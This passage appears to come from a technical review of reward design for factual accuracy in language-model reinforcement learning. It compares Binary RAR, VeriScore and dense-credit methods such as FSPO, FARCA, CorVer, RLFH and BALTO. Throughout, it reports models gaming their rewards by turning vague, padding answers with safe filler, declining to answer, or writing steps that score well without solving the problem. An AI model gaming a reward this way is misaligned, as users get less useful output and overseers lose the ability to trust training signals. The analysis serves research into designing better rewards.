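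Binary RAR made the 8B model's biographies much shorter, mostly because the model dropped wrong claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the average number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. Every rule in the earlier sections except a plain count would score the shorter biographies higher. For example, F1@20 rises from 0.35 to 0.51 at these average counts.

Some answers also gained detail. When asked about American states named after royalty, the untrained model made mistakes about Connecticut and Rhode Island. The trained model left these out and added relevant examples. According to Chen, Asai and colleagues, the VeriScore model instead tended to make general, trivially true statements.

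On short questions, the model learned to output "I don't know," which Binary RAR scores as 1, the same as a correct answer. After training, the 8B model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set about subjects of varying fame. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% of the questions to 26.8%, while its right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When Chen, Asai and colleagues required an answer to every question, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not erased the model's knowledge.

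### What keeps the answers from shrinking

Since "I don't know" always earns the full reward, training on Binary RAR alone would give a model no incentive to answer any question it might get wrong. The KL penalty provides that incentive. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 0.001, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score dropped. With a weight of 0.003, its answers stayed detailed.

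This result is hard to reconcile with the claim in their plain-language summary of the method that "Models can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers." The reward by itself favours both, and how far the model moves toward such answers depends on the penalty.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also argue from theory that Binary RAR makes responses with errors less likely without changing the relative frequencies of error-free ones. The argument rests on a standard result about training with a KL penalty. If the penalty has weight β, the model that best balances reward and penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

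original probability × e^(reward/β)

With a binary reward, training multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor. If the original model wrote one error-free answer twice as often as another, the trained model does too. A continuous reward applies different factors to responses with different scores, so it can also change the model's style among answers that contain no mistakes.

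The result is exact only if every error-free response is equally likely to pass. Suppose the verifier passes short correct answers 91% of the time and long correct ones 90% of the time. At β = 0.003, that one-point difference multiplies the odds in favour of the short answers by e^(0.01/0.003), or about 28. At β = 0.001, it multiplies them by about 22,000. Training for 2,000 steps probably doesn't get close to either optimum, but the formula may explain why a weaker penalty led to such short answers.

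### Which change made the difference

Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute Binary RAR's results to using a binary score and judging the response as a whole. But Binary RAR differs from the VeriScore reward in several ways, so they also tried three intermediate rewards.

| Reward | What the verifier judges | What counts against it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | Each claim | Lack of support | Share of claims |
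| Thresholded VeriScore | Each claim | Lack of support | 0 or 1, split at a share of 0.5 |
| Contradiction-only VeriScore | Each claim | Contradiction | Share of claims |
| Rating | Whole response | Contradiction | 0 to 10 |
| Binary RAR | Whole response | Contradiction | 0 or 1 |

Thresholded VeriScore made the model less helpful, and Chen, Asai and colleagues found that it was still sensitive to the style of the answer, so a binary score is not enough on its own. But this version is much more lenient than all-or-nothing scoring, because a response passes if about half its claims are supported. With the example verifier, A and B would each pass more than 90% of the time, and C roughly three quarters of the time.

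With the contradiction-only share as the reward, the model wrote correct statements that were less relevant to the question, as the break-even rule for precision predicts. A safe general statement almost never contradicts anything, so adding one raises the share of claims without a contradiction. Under Binary RAR, such a statement could not offset a contradiction elsewhere in the answer.

The comparison with the 0-to-10 rating comes closest to testing the binary form alone, since both scores use the same verifier and the same kind of evidence. The model trained on the rating learned to write in styles that the verifier rated highly, which counts in favour of the binary score. But the rating measures the verifier's confidence rather than the share of correct claims. The verifier is told to rate how confident it is that the response contains an error, with 5 for uncertain and 8 to 10 for very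 confident that everything is accurate. A more assured tone might therefore raise the rating even if the facts stayed the same.

The missing experiment would check each claim separately and score the response 0 if any claim is contradicted. Comparing it with the contradiction-only share would show the effect of all-or-nothing scoring, and comparing it with Binary RAR would show the effect of reading the response as a whole.

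Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained the VeriScore model for only 1,000 steps, compared with 2,000 for most runs, because longer training damaged its general abilities. With more training it might have made fewer factual errors, but it would probably also have become even less helpful. A relevance term might have reduced that loss, as the judge did for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.

Instruction following provides a cleaner test of the binary form. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick with a list of criteria for each prompt and changed only how the reward combined the verdicts. The model scored 58.1 when the reward was all-or-nothing, 53.6 when it was the share of criteria met, and 55.7 when it was a mixture of the two. He, Li and colleagues suggest that the share may be a noisier signal.

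Their benchmark also counts a response as successful only if it meets every criterion, so the all-or-nothing reward matched the test, unlike the share of criteria met. The lists were short, averaging between 6 and 10 criteria in the benchmark, and the verifier had been fine-tuned on human judgments. With eight criteria and a false-refute rate of 0.02, a fully correct response passes 85% of the time.

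### Whether a binary score is less noisy

Chen, Asai and colleagues also argue that a binary score reduces noise from the verifier's biases. Whether it reduces noise from random errors in separate claim verdicts depends on how often the verifier rejects true claims. The table compares two responses with 20 claims each, one entirely true and the other with a single false claim. It divides the average gap between their scores by the noise in that gap, so a higher figure means that the reward separates them more reliably. The false-support rate is 0.05 throughout.

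| False-refute rate (b) | Precision | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

With the example verifier, precision separates the two responses three times as well as all-or-nothing scoring does. The two rules are about equal at b = 0.05, and below that all-or-nothing scoring is slightly better. It works best when responses are already close to perfect. If one response has 16 true claims out of 20 and another has 12, both nearly always score zero, so the reward rarely distinguishes them.

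Binary RAR makes one judgment per response, so its errors don't multiply across claims. To match a whole-response verifier that wrongly rejects 10% of correct 20-claim answers, a claim verifier would need a b of about 0.005, which is far below any rate estimated for VeriScore. We can't tell from the training results whether Qwen3-32B is that accurate. Checking twenty claims against eight passages in one pass also gives it more chances to overlook a mistake.

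### A near tie in a later comparison

In May 2026, *Only Say What You Know* used both rewards as baselines for a different method. Its version of the VeriScore reward includes the terms for detail and relevance. The table shows the average F1@K, as a percentage, over five sets of long-form questions.

| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
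| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards are never more than 0.7 points apart, and each is ahead on some models. Neither improved the two smaller Qwen3 models much, although Chen, Asai and colleagues reported large gains on those models. F1@K also depends on recall, so it could hide a gain in precision, but precision on biographies did not rise. Qwen3-8B's precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6% with Binary RAR, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues had measured a rise from 23.8% to 54.2%.

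Qwen3-8B's average precision was 2.4 points higher with Binary RAR than with the VeriScore reward. Most of that lead came from the hard Factory questions, where precision was 67.6% with Binary RAR and 56.9% with VeriScore. Recall on those questions was lower with Binary RAR, at 73.1% compared with 84.3%. The all-or-nothing rule should produce this trade-off, with fewer claims and a larger share of them correct, but the other four models did not show it on Factory.

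The Llama results are harder to attribute to the reward. All-or-nothing scoring never rewards an extra claim, yet Llama-3.1-8B's average recall rose from 67.7% to 81.0% with Binary RAR, almost the same rise as with the VeriScore reward. On Factory, precision fell by about 8 points under both. Such different rewards are unlikely to change a model in the same way, so the cause may be something the runs had in common. The Llama models did not reason before answering by default, so the researchers first trained them to do so. If the untrained scores were measured before that step, that training could account for much of the gain under either reward.

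## Sending each verdict to the tokens that made the claim

Nearly every rule so far gives all the tokens of a response the same advantage, which can penalize true claims even when the verifier makes no mistakes. In the group of A, B and C, with precision as the reward and every verdict correct, B has an advantage of −0.12, so the update makes B's 16 true claims less likely along with its 4 false ones.

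Dense credit gives the tokens of each claim or sentence their own training signal. The verifier already checks claims one at a time, so the only addition needed is a way to match each verdict to the words it concerns.

### Credit error and verdict error

Training can make a true claim less likely or a false claim more likely for two reasons. One is a credit error, where the claim is rewarded or penalized because of how the rest of its response scored. The other is a verdict error, where the verifier mislabels the claim itself.

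The table counts the claims that training pushes in the wrong direction. The shared-advantage column assumes perfect verdicts. The dense-credit column uses the example verifier (a = 0.05, b = 0.20), and there a supported verdict pushes a claim up and an unsupported one pushes it down.

| Response | Shared advantage | Wrong pushes, shared advantage | Wrong pushes, dense credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (5 claims, 5 true) | positive | 0 | 1.0 |
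| B (20 claims, 16 true) | negative | 16 | 3.4 |
| C (40 claims, 26 true) | negative | 26 | 5.9 |

The shared advantage pushes 42 of the 65 claims in the wrong direction, even though every verdict is correct. Dense credit pushes about 10 in the wrong direction, all because of verdict errors. But dense credit does worse on A, where every claim is true and the verifier wrongly rejects one on average. And if B were in a weaker group and scored above the mean, the shared advantage would wrongly reinforce only its 4 false claims, barely more than dense credit's 3.4 mistakes.

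*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the basic update for a response as

(reward − baseline) × sum over tokens of the gradient of the token's log-probability

Each token's gradient is the direction that makes that token more likely, and all the gradients share the same multiplier. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits this multiplier into the token's own contribution and the other tokens' contributions, which it calls "aliased credit". If 20 claims contribute equally and independently, 95% of the variance in each claim's signal comes from the other 19.

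### What a shared advantage gets right

Errors in assigning credit to tokens are noise that averages out. If two 20-claim responses differ only in the birth year they give, the one with the right year scores 0.05 higher on precision. An update from one group may still favor the wrong year, but over enough samples the model becomes more likely to give the right one. Under Dr. GRPO, the average update points in the direction that raises the expected reward.

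Learning a single fact from the precision of whole responses takes many samples. Suppose half the responses to a prompt give the right year and half the wrong one, and the example verifier checks them. The right year raises expected precision by only 0.0375, while the other 19 verdicts move precision by about 0.10 from one response to the next. The average difference takes roughly 125 responses to reach twice its standard error, compared with about three when only the verdict on the year is used. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained with only four responses per question. With so few, a model probably learns habits that help on many prompts, such as leaving out doubtful details, more easily than it learns individual facts.

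Dense credit gains this speed but no longer averages errors within a response. When the verifier wrongly rejects one of B's true claims, a precision reward spreads the small loss over all of B's tokens, while dense credit applies the whole error to the tokens of that one claim.

Local credit can also miss the effect of an early claim on later ones. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then made further false claims to justify it. When asked separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognized 87%. A penalty on each false claim would treat the first mistake like any other, even though it led to the rest.

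This seems to be less of a problem in biographies. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies, falsified a fact in the first sentence of each and had the model continue. In one case they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The precision of the second sentence fell from 92.0% to 91.5%, and precision over all the later sentences rose from 90.8% to 91.2%. A wrong date gives a model little to build on, though, and a wrong profession might lower precision more.

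A developer can measure later effects directly. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes VinePPO, which samples several continuations from a point partway through a response and uses their average reward as the value of that point. For a factuality reward, the verifier would have to check every continuation, so sampling four before each of B's 20 claims would add 80 texts to check for one response. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, instead train a model to estimate these values, and its estimates improve as it sees more sampled responses. Learned estimates are less noisy than single rewards, but any consistent mistake in them biases training.

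### Flipping the sign of a sentence

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) proposed an early version of dense credit for factuality, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO). They aimed to correct the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. They examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did not, and found that most of R1's errors came from wrong intermediate steps.

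FSPO trains on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the dataset supplies the passages. A verifier, HHEM-2.1, compares each sentence of the reasoning with them. The sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The response's reward is 1 or 0 for the final answer plus the average sentence score. GRPO turns this into an advantage A, and FSPO then adjusts A for the tokens of each sentence:

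- a supported sentence gets |A|
- a contradicted sentence gets −|A|
- a neutral sentence keeps A

If each of B's claims were its own sentence and all the verdicts were right, the 16 true claims would get an advantage of +0.12 and any contradicted ones −0.12. The signs would then be correct, but the size would still depend on how far the response's reward is from the group mean. C's advantage is −1.16, so its true claims would be reinforced nearly ten times as strongly as B's, although C is less accurate.

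Li and Ng argue that any supported or contradicted sentence gives the model something to learn from, even when the final answer is wrong. Their rule doesn't achieve this when the advantage is zero, because flipping its sign leaves it at zero. Including the average sentence score in the reward makes this less common by reducing exact ties within a group.

Flipping also changes what training optimizes, because FSPO reinforces a true sentence even when that sentence leads to the wrong answer, for instance by describing the wrong person.

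After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 2,000 of these questions and about 8,500 mathematics problems, its accuracy on HaluEval-QA, which asks a model to pick the correct answer from two options, rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. Its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. FSPO also beat a version of GRPO that added the same sentence scores only to the response's reward. This comparison is more useful here because the two methods differ only in how they assign credit to tokens.

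Later comparisons of FSPO with GRPO gave mixed results. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both on questions that a model should either answer or decline. With Llama-3.1-8B, FSPO gave fewer wrong answers than GRPO (11.8% against 16.1%) but also fewer correct ones (73.0% against 80.7%). With Qwen2.5-7B, it gave more wrong answers and fewer correct ones. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) ran each method five times. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, FSPO's answers matched the reference answers better than GRPO's (54.2 against 38.7), but the supplied text supported fewer of them (69.5% against 77.3%).

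Training settings may explain part of the disagreement. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with FSPO. With the main settings from Li and Ng's paper, they found no gain in average accuracy over the untrained model's 40.7%. Accuracy reached 44.4% when they used a higher learning rate, a stronger KL penalty, less random sampling and twice as many responses per question.

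### Weakening the push instead of reversing it

Gui and colleagues keep the sign of the advantage and multiply it by a factor α when the verdict disagrees with it. Of the values they tried, α = 0 worked best. With that value, if B is below average, its supported claims get no push and its unsupported claims get the full penalty. The example verifier would then wrongly penalize 3.2 true claims on average. If B were above average, rejected true claims would get no push and only 0.2 false claims would be rewarded on average. This method produces fewer wrong pushes than flipping the sign, but the model learns nothing from the supported claims in a below-average response.

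In an ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, adding this adjustment to the new answer reward raised correct answers from 79.8% to 82.4% and lowered wrong ones from 8.8% to 7.3%. Adding it to ordinary GRPO lowered both correct and wrong answers, so the benefit depends on the reward it modifies.

Nie and colleagues use the name FaithRL for a different method. When the verifier finds an unsupported sentence, the method cuts the reasoning just before it and has the model continue from there. The two versions share a beginning, so the difference between their rewards reflects only the bad sentence and what followed it. This includes the sentence's effect on later text without sampling continuations at every position. Without the resampling, the share of supported answers fell from 79.8% to 67.2%. The model also learned to write correct but uninformative sentences for the sentence reward, so Nie and colleagues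 had to penalize them.

### From a claim back to its words

When a sentence contains both true and false claims, giving it a single verdict repeats the credit error on a smaller scale, by rewarding the false claims or penalizing the true ones. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined reasoning that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for 100 questions and found that many single steps mixed correct and incorrect claims. Shared credit had the wrong sign for a substantial portion of the claims, rewarding some labeled incorrect or penalizing some labeled correct.

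Fact-Aligned Reliability-Aware Credit Assignment uses GPT-4o to split each sentence into claims and copy out the words that express each one. In the prompt's example, "Marie Curie was a famous chemist, physicist, and writer" contains three claims, which are matched to "Marie Curie was a famous chemist", "physicist" and "writer". If Curie was not a writer, the penalty should apply only to the word "writer".

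The program then checks the matches using a set of rules. When a name appears twice in a sentence, it works from left to right so that a later claim doesn't attach to the earlier mention. If GPT-4o replaced a pronoun with a name to make the claim readable on its own, the program has to match the name to the original pronoun. It discards any claim whose words it can't find. During training, it matched about 98.3% of the claims.

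The words that state a false claim aren't always the cause of the error. If a model names the wrong building and then gives the right one's opening date, the verifier rejects the date, and the penalty falls on the date's tokens rather than the building's name.

### Checking again without the key evidence

The verifier, an open version of HHEM-2.1, gives each claim a support score h between 0 and 1. FARCA rescales this score to r = 2h − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1, so an uncertain verdict, with h near 0.5, has less effect than a confident one.

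The method then finds the evidence sentence most similar to the claim, removes that sentence and runs the verifier again. If the score barely changes, the verdict probably didn't depend on that evidence, and the verifier may have relied on how plausible the claim sounds. In the pilot, Xie and colleagues compared the verdicts of three verifiers with human labels, and all three were more accurate on claims whose scores changed more.

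If Δ is the change in r, the reliability weight is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Δ − 0.16)/0.2))

The value 0.16 is the median change in a calibration sample, so a verdict with a typical change gets a weight of 0.5. The tokens of the claim then receive a blend of the response's advantage A and the claim's own verdict:

blended advantage = (1 − w) × A + w × r × |A|

Suppose a response has an advantage of −0.8 and includes a well-supported claim with r = 0.9. Without the key sentence, r falls to 0.57, so Δ is 0.33 and w is 0.70. The blended advantage is 0.3 × (−0.8) + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about +0.26. Training therefore makes the claim slightly more likely and most of the response less likely.

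The next table compares this with FSPO, treating each claim as its own sentence and a negative r as a contradiction. The lowest possible weight is 0.31, for a verdict that doesn't change at all.

| Response's advantage | r | w | FSPO | FARCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.70 | +0.80 | +0.26 |
| −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.31 | +0.80 | −0.33 |
| −0.8 | −0.9 | 0.70 | −0.80 | −0.74 |
| +0.8 | −0.9 | 0.70 | −0.80 | −0.26 |
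| +0.8 | −0.9 | 0.31 | −0.80 | +0.33 |

When r is 0.9 or −0.9, a conflicting verdict reverses the sign of the shared advantage only if w is above 0.53. During training, the sign changed for 10.7% of the matched spans, so the method mostly adjusts the strength of the shared advantage.

A token in several claims gets the average of their blended advantages, and a token in no claim keeps A. The verdicts also affect A, because the response's reward is the sum of a format score (+1 or −1), an answer score (+1 or −1) and the average of w × r over its claims.

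The second check could give a well-supported claim a low weight when two passages state the same fact, because removing one leaves the score high. Web search often returns overlapping pages, so this could happen more often with VeriScore's evidence than with a few Wikipedia passages.

The method may also give the least weight to verdicts that correctly identify errors. A claim that the evidence contradicts has a low support score, and may still have one after the contradicting sentence is removed. Xie and colleagues report corrections of similar average strength for contradicted and supported claims (77.1% and 75.6% on their normalized scale), so the effect may be small in practice.

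### Results on two small models

Xie and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 8,523 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions with supplied Wikipedia passages, sampling six responses per prompt. The table gives the average score on four hallucination tests: SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, HalluQA and HaluEval-QA. KnowRL uses its fact checks in a reward for the whole response.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
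|---|---|---|
| None | 17.94 | 13.45 |
| GRPO, mathematics only | 9.67 | 7.43 |
| GRPO, all the data | 23.21 | 18.03 |
| KnowRL | 22.66 | 17.95 |
| FSPO | 20.04 | 16.18 |
| FaithRL (Gui and colleagues) | 23.61 | 18.36 |
| FARCA | 25.36 | 20.57 |

GRPO trained on all the data beats both KnowRL and FSPO, even though it rewards only the format and the final answer. So most of the gain over the untrained models comes simply from training on factual questions. FARCA adds another 2.2 points on Qwen and 2.5 on Llama.

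The ablations on Qwen remove one part at a time. When every token in a sentence gets the average of that sentence's claims, the score falls from 25.36 to 24.40. Setting every reliability weight to 1 gives 24.43, and replacing r with a hard label of +1, 0 or −1 gives 24.89. All three versions still beat every other method in the table, so no single part accounts for the improvement.

These differences are small enough for chance to matter, and Xie and colleagues report no repeated runs. On HalluQA, removing token matching lowers the score by about eight answers out of 450. The mathematics results are puzzling. FARCA scored 63.2% on MATH-500 and GRPO with all the data scored 53.2%, although both used ordinary GRPO on the mathematics problems. Better credit assignment on factual claims might also improve mathematics, but a gap that large could mean that the runs differed in some other way.

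This setting is very different from writing a biography and checking its claims with web search. The method assigns credit to the reasoning, and the final answers are short and have an answer key. The dataset supplies relevant passages, which avoids most of the search failures that make VeriScore reject true claims. The four tests score answers and don't measure what share of the model's claims are true. The method also needs GPT-4o to process every sentence of reasoning and the verifier to check every claim twice.

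### Replacing the verifier with word counts

Fan and colleagues' method, CorVer, gives up most of this precision to save time. It uses a model with 0.5 billion parameters to extract one subject and one object from each sentence, then uses an index to count how often their words appear near each other in Wikipedia. The sentence's tokens get a reward of −0.2 for a count of zero, −0.1 for 1 to 4, 0 for 5 to 19, and +0.1 for 20 or more. All tokens also share a reward for the format and the final answer.

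Counts are an unreliable way to judge whether a sentence is correct. Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, as were 81% of those with a count of at least 20. In one response about the Philadelphia Flyers, CorVer penalized a sentence with an invented governor of Pennsylvania. But it rewarded another for the claim that the team beat the Buffalo Sabres, even though the game number and date in that sentence were wrong.

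The small sentence rewards limit the damage. A right answer earns 3 points more than a wrong one, while sentence rewards differ by at most 0.3. If half the answers in a group are right, a sentence in a wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.93 with the best count and −1.13 with the worst, so the sign depends on whether the answer is right. The counts matter much more when every answer in a group is right or every answer is wrong, because the rewards then vary little between responses and dividing by their standard deviation magnifies differences in the counts, including those caused by errors.

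On two Qwen3 models, training took an average of 1 hour 49 minutes with CorVer and 10 hours with FSPO. Average accuracy on five sets of short questions was 35.5% with CorVer and 32.0% with FSPO.

CorVer also isolates the effect of dense credit with an ablation that averages the same counts into a single score for the response. For Llama-3.2-3B, average accuracy was 32.6% without the counts, 35.5% with the averaged score and 37.7% with a separate reward for each sentence. Rewarding each sentence separately therefore accounts for a little over two fifths of the gain from the counts. Fan and colleagues trained each version only once, but the separate rewards did better on all five sets.

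They also checked the reasoning itself with a version of FActScore. Precision rose from 83.7% to 85.0%, and supported claims per response rose from 1.29 to 1.44. The average response contains fewer than two claims, so a shared advantage has few opportunities to wrongly penalize a true one. Dense credit could help more in a 20-claim biography.

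## Balancing reward and penalty within a response

Dense credit also affects response length, because each additional claim brings another reward or penalty. If a supported claim adds u to the total and an unsupported one subtracts v, including a claim raises the expected total only when its probability of being supported is above v/(u + v). Without a penalty, this threshold is 0, so padding always raises the expected total. If there is a penalty but no bonus, the threshold is 1 and the best response makes no claims.

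This calculation fits Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which credits each token with the rewards that come after it. The pressure is less direct in methods that give each token only its own verdict. Rewarding every supported claim makes safe claims more common. Penalties alone shift probability from claims to anything unpenalized, such as vague wording or the token that ends the response.

Both problems also arose when researchers rewarded individual steps of mathematical solutions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) credited each step with the sum of the rewards that followed it. Training collapsed almost at once because the model learned to write thinking steps, which scored well, without solving the problem. They also saw responses shrink to one step or none. Their remedy was to credit each step with the lowest remaining reward instead of the sum, so that adding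 more good steps would not increase the credit.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes models that could raise their reward by repeating unnecessary steps, and proposes two fixes. One caps the step rewards so that most steps earn zero and only poor ones lose reward. The other rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score, so the later scores cancel out of the total.

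A cap that leaves only penalties can favour stopping early. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves this for a simple case in which each token's reward is its log-probability under another model, which is never positive. If the end token is at least as probable under that model as any other next token, ending the response immediately gives the highest total reward.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues trained one reward model to score the facts in each sentence of a factual answer and another to score the completeness of the whole answer. In their illustration, a factual sentence adds 0.5 and an incorrect one subtracts 0.5, so a sentence breaks even when its probability of being correct is 0.5. The completeness score is given once per response, so it discourages omissions without rewarding every extra sentence. In CorVer,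 Fan and colleagues instead normalized rewards using each response's average reward per token, not its total, and added a penalty for excess length.

### An informativeness reward that levels off

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, offset the penalties for false claims with a separate reward for information. In their method, Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH), the model checks its own responses. It splits each sentence into claims, compares them with Wikipedia passages, and rates from 1 to 5 how much each claim helps to answer the question. Two functions, f and g, turn the verdict and the rating into numbers:

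truthfulness reward of a claim = f × |g|

informativeness reward of a sentence = 1.2 × log(1 + sum of g over its claims)

The sum has a floor of −0.9. For Qwen2.5-7B, f is 0.45 for a correct claim, −1.7 for a wrong one and −1.0 for one the passages don't settle. The value of g is 0.75 for a relevant fact, rated 3.

If every claim that fails is judged wrong, the truthfulness reward alone has a break-even probability of 0.79. With natural logarithms, the informativeness reward adds 0.67 for the first relevant fact in a sentence, 0.43 for the second and 0.31 for the third, which lowers their break-even probabilities to about 0.37, 0.53 and 0.60.

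But the logarithm is computed separately for each sentence. Three relevant facts earn an informativeness reward of 1.41 if they share a sentence and 2.01 if each has its own, so this reward limits how much the model packs into a sentence but not how much it writes. False claims earn it too, because it doesn't depend on the verdict. The ratings do discourage filler, since a true claim rated useless has a net reward of −0.18.

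Wen and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 questions with PPO. They also tried summing the feedback into one reward per sentence or per response. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect facts in biographies.

| Reward given for | Qwen2.5-7B, correct | Incorrect | Llama-3.1-8B, correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.9 | 23.1 | 17.6 | 12.5 |
| Whole response | 20.2 | 20.0 | 15.9 | 9.3 |
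| Each sentence | 19.7 | 18.4 | 17.1 | 10.8 |
| Each claim | 17.5 | 15.5 | 17.3 | 11.0 |

For Qwen, finer rewards removed more errors but also more correct facts, and the share of biography requests it answered fell from 73% to 59%. For Llama, claim-level rewards kept almost all the correct facts. Claim-level rewards gave both models their highest average precision across three test sets, 66.8% for Qwen and 68.6% for Llama, up from about 64% before training.

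The choice of verifier affected length more than the granularity of the reward did. Llama's biographies contained 6.8 correct facts when a fixed copy of Qwen checked its claims, compared with 17.3 when Llama checked its own. Qwen may have rejected more claims, which would push Llama strongly towards saying less because its settings make the penalty for a wrong claim eleven times the reward for a correct one. Wen and colleagues don't give the verifiers' error rates, so this explanation is a guess.

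### Matching the reward to the penalty

RLFH depends on a dozen hand-chosen numbers, whereas *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets the size of the reward from the number of errors in the response. A pilot study motivated the method, Balanced Token-Level Policy Optimization. In the study, Qwen3-8B answered financial questions from supplied documents. On average, only 2.77% of the tokens in a response were hallucinated (median 1.87%), meaning that they stated something the documents did not support. Yet 94.7% of the groups of eight responses included at least one with a hallucination. A penalty on the whole response would therefore fall mostly on text without errors.

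BALTO's verifier extracts the claims, checks them against the documents and copies out the exact words responsible for each error. If a response has N⁻ hallucinated tokens and N⁺ tokens in supported claims, the advantages are

- −1 for each hallucinated token
- N⁻/N⁺ for each token in a supported claim
- 0 for every other token

The penalties add up to −N⁻ and the rewards to +N⁻, so the total is zero. A response with no detected error gets no advantage anywhere, so adding safe claims to an already correct answer is not rewarded. If a response has errors but no supported claims, only the penalties apply.

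When a response wrongly states that "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", BALTO penalizes only "11.4%" and assigns zero to the rest of the claim. The correct sentence would probably also mention total revenue and 2024, so penalizing those words would teach the model to avoid the subject. Penalizing the figure makes other figures more likely in its place, but doesn't identify the right one. If the verifier can't isolate the error, BALTO penalizes the whole claim.

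Suppose each claim in response B is 20 tokens long, and each of its four false claims contains a three-token error. Then N⁻ is 12 and N⁺ is 320. Each supported token gets 12/320, or 0.0375, and the other 68 tokens of the false claims get nothing. The hallucinated tokens make up 3% of the response, close to the average in the pilot. The table shows the sum of the advantages under three rules, and how it changes if B also includes 20 true general statements or omits its false claims.

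| Response | Penalties only | +1 per supported token | BALTO | BALTO's reward per supported token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −12 | +308 | 0 | 0.0375 |
| B with 20 safe claims added | −12 | +708 | 0 | 0.0167 |
| B without its false claims | 0 | +320 | 0 | 0 |

With a fixed reward of 1, padding more than doubles the total, while removing the errors barely changes it. BALTO instead divides the same reward into smaller shares when a response is padded.

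Length still matters even though the total is zero. BALTO divides each response's update by its number of supported and hallucinated tokens, which is 332 for B and 732 for the padded version. Padding therefore cuts the penalty on each hallucinated token by more than half, much as GRPO's division by length does. BALTO also rewards true claims more when the response contains more errors. With the same token counts, each supported token in response C gets 0.081, more than twice as much as in B, although C is less accurate.

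### Results on three benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested the method on three sets of questions with supplied documents. ConFiQA uses passages altered to contradict well-known facts, RAGTruth mixes several kinds of task, and FinLLM-Eval is the financial set from the pilot. The comparison included GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward, GRPO with precision as the reward, and FSPO, the sign-flipping method of Li and Ng. All used verdicts from the same verifier, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

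In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of responses with no unsupported claim. The second is the percentage with at least as many claims as the untrained model's response to the same prompt.

| Model and training | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 68.2 / – | 40.4 / – | 34.6 / – |
| All-or-nothing | 92.8 / 93.5 | 89.8 / 55.6 | 90.2 / 39.1 |
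| Precision | 94.5 / 95.2 | 92.0 / 73.8 | 91.7 / 51.1 |
| FSPO | 94.8 / 97.3 | 73.1 / 84.9 | 59.4 / 82.0 |
| BALTO | 97.5 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 80.3 / – | 62.2 / – | 57.1 / – |
| All-or-nothing | 97.8 / 96.3 | 89.8 / 21.3 | 82.0 / 23.3 |
| Precision | 88.0 / 92.8 | 93.1 / 50.9 | 78.2 / 43.6 |
| BALTO | 99.0 / 96.2 | 94.0 / 56.7 | 88.7 / 42.1 |

FSPO's results for the 4B model are left out here because the published figures are identical to the 8B model's in every column, probably through a copying mistake.

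BALTO has the highest share of error-free responses in all six settings, but some of its leads are tiny. The FinLLM-Eval percentages are all consistent with a test set of 133 prompts. If that is the size, BALTO's lead over precision training on the 8B model is a single response. Li and colleagues also used the same verifier to train and evaluate the models, so the scores may partly reflect what that verifier accepts. The MT-RAG benchmark is a more independent check because it measures word overlap with reference answers. BALTO raised recall on it from 44.7% to 47.4%, while precision training left recall almost unchanged at 44.4%.

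The table also compares all-or-nothing scoring with precision on the same claim verdicts. All-or-nothing scoring led to fewer claims per response in five of the six settings, as expected from its break-even probability of 1. Although it rewards only error-free responses, it produced a higher share of them than precision did in just two settings.

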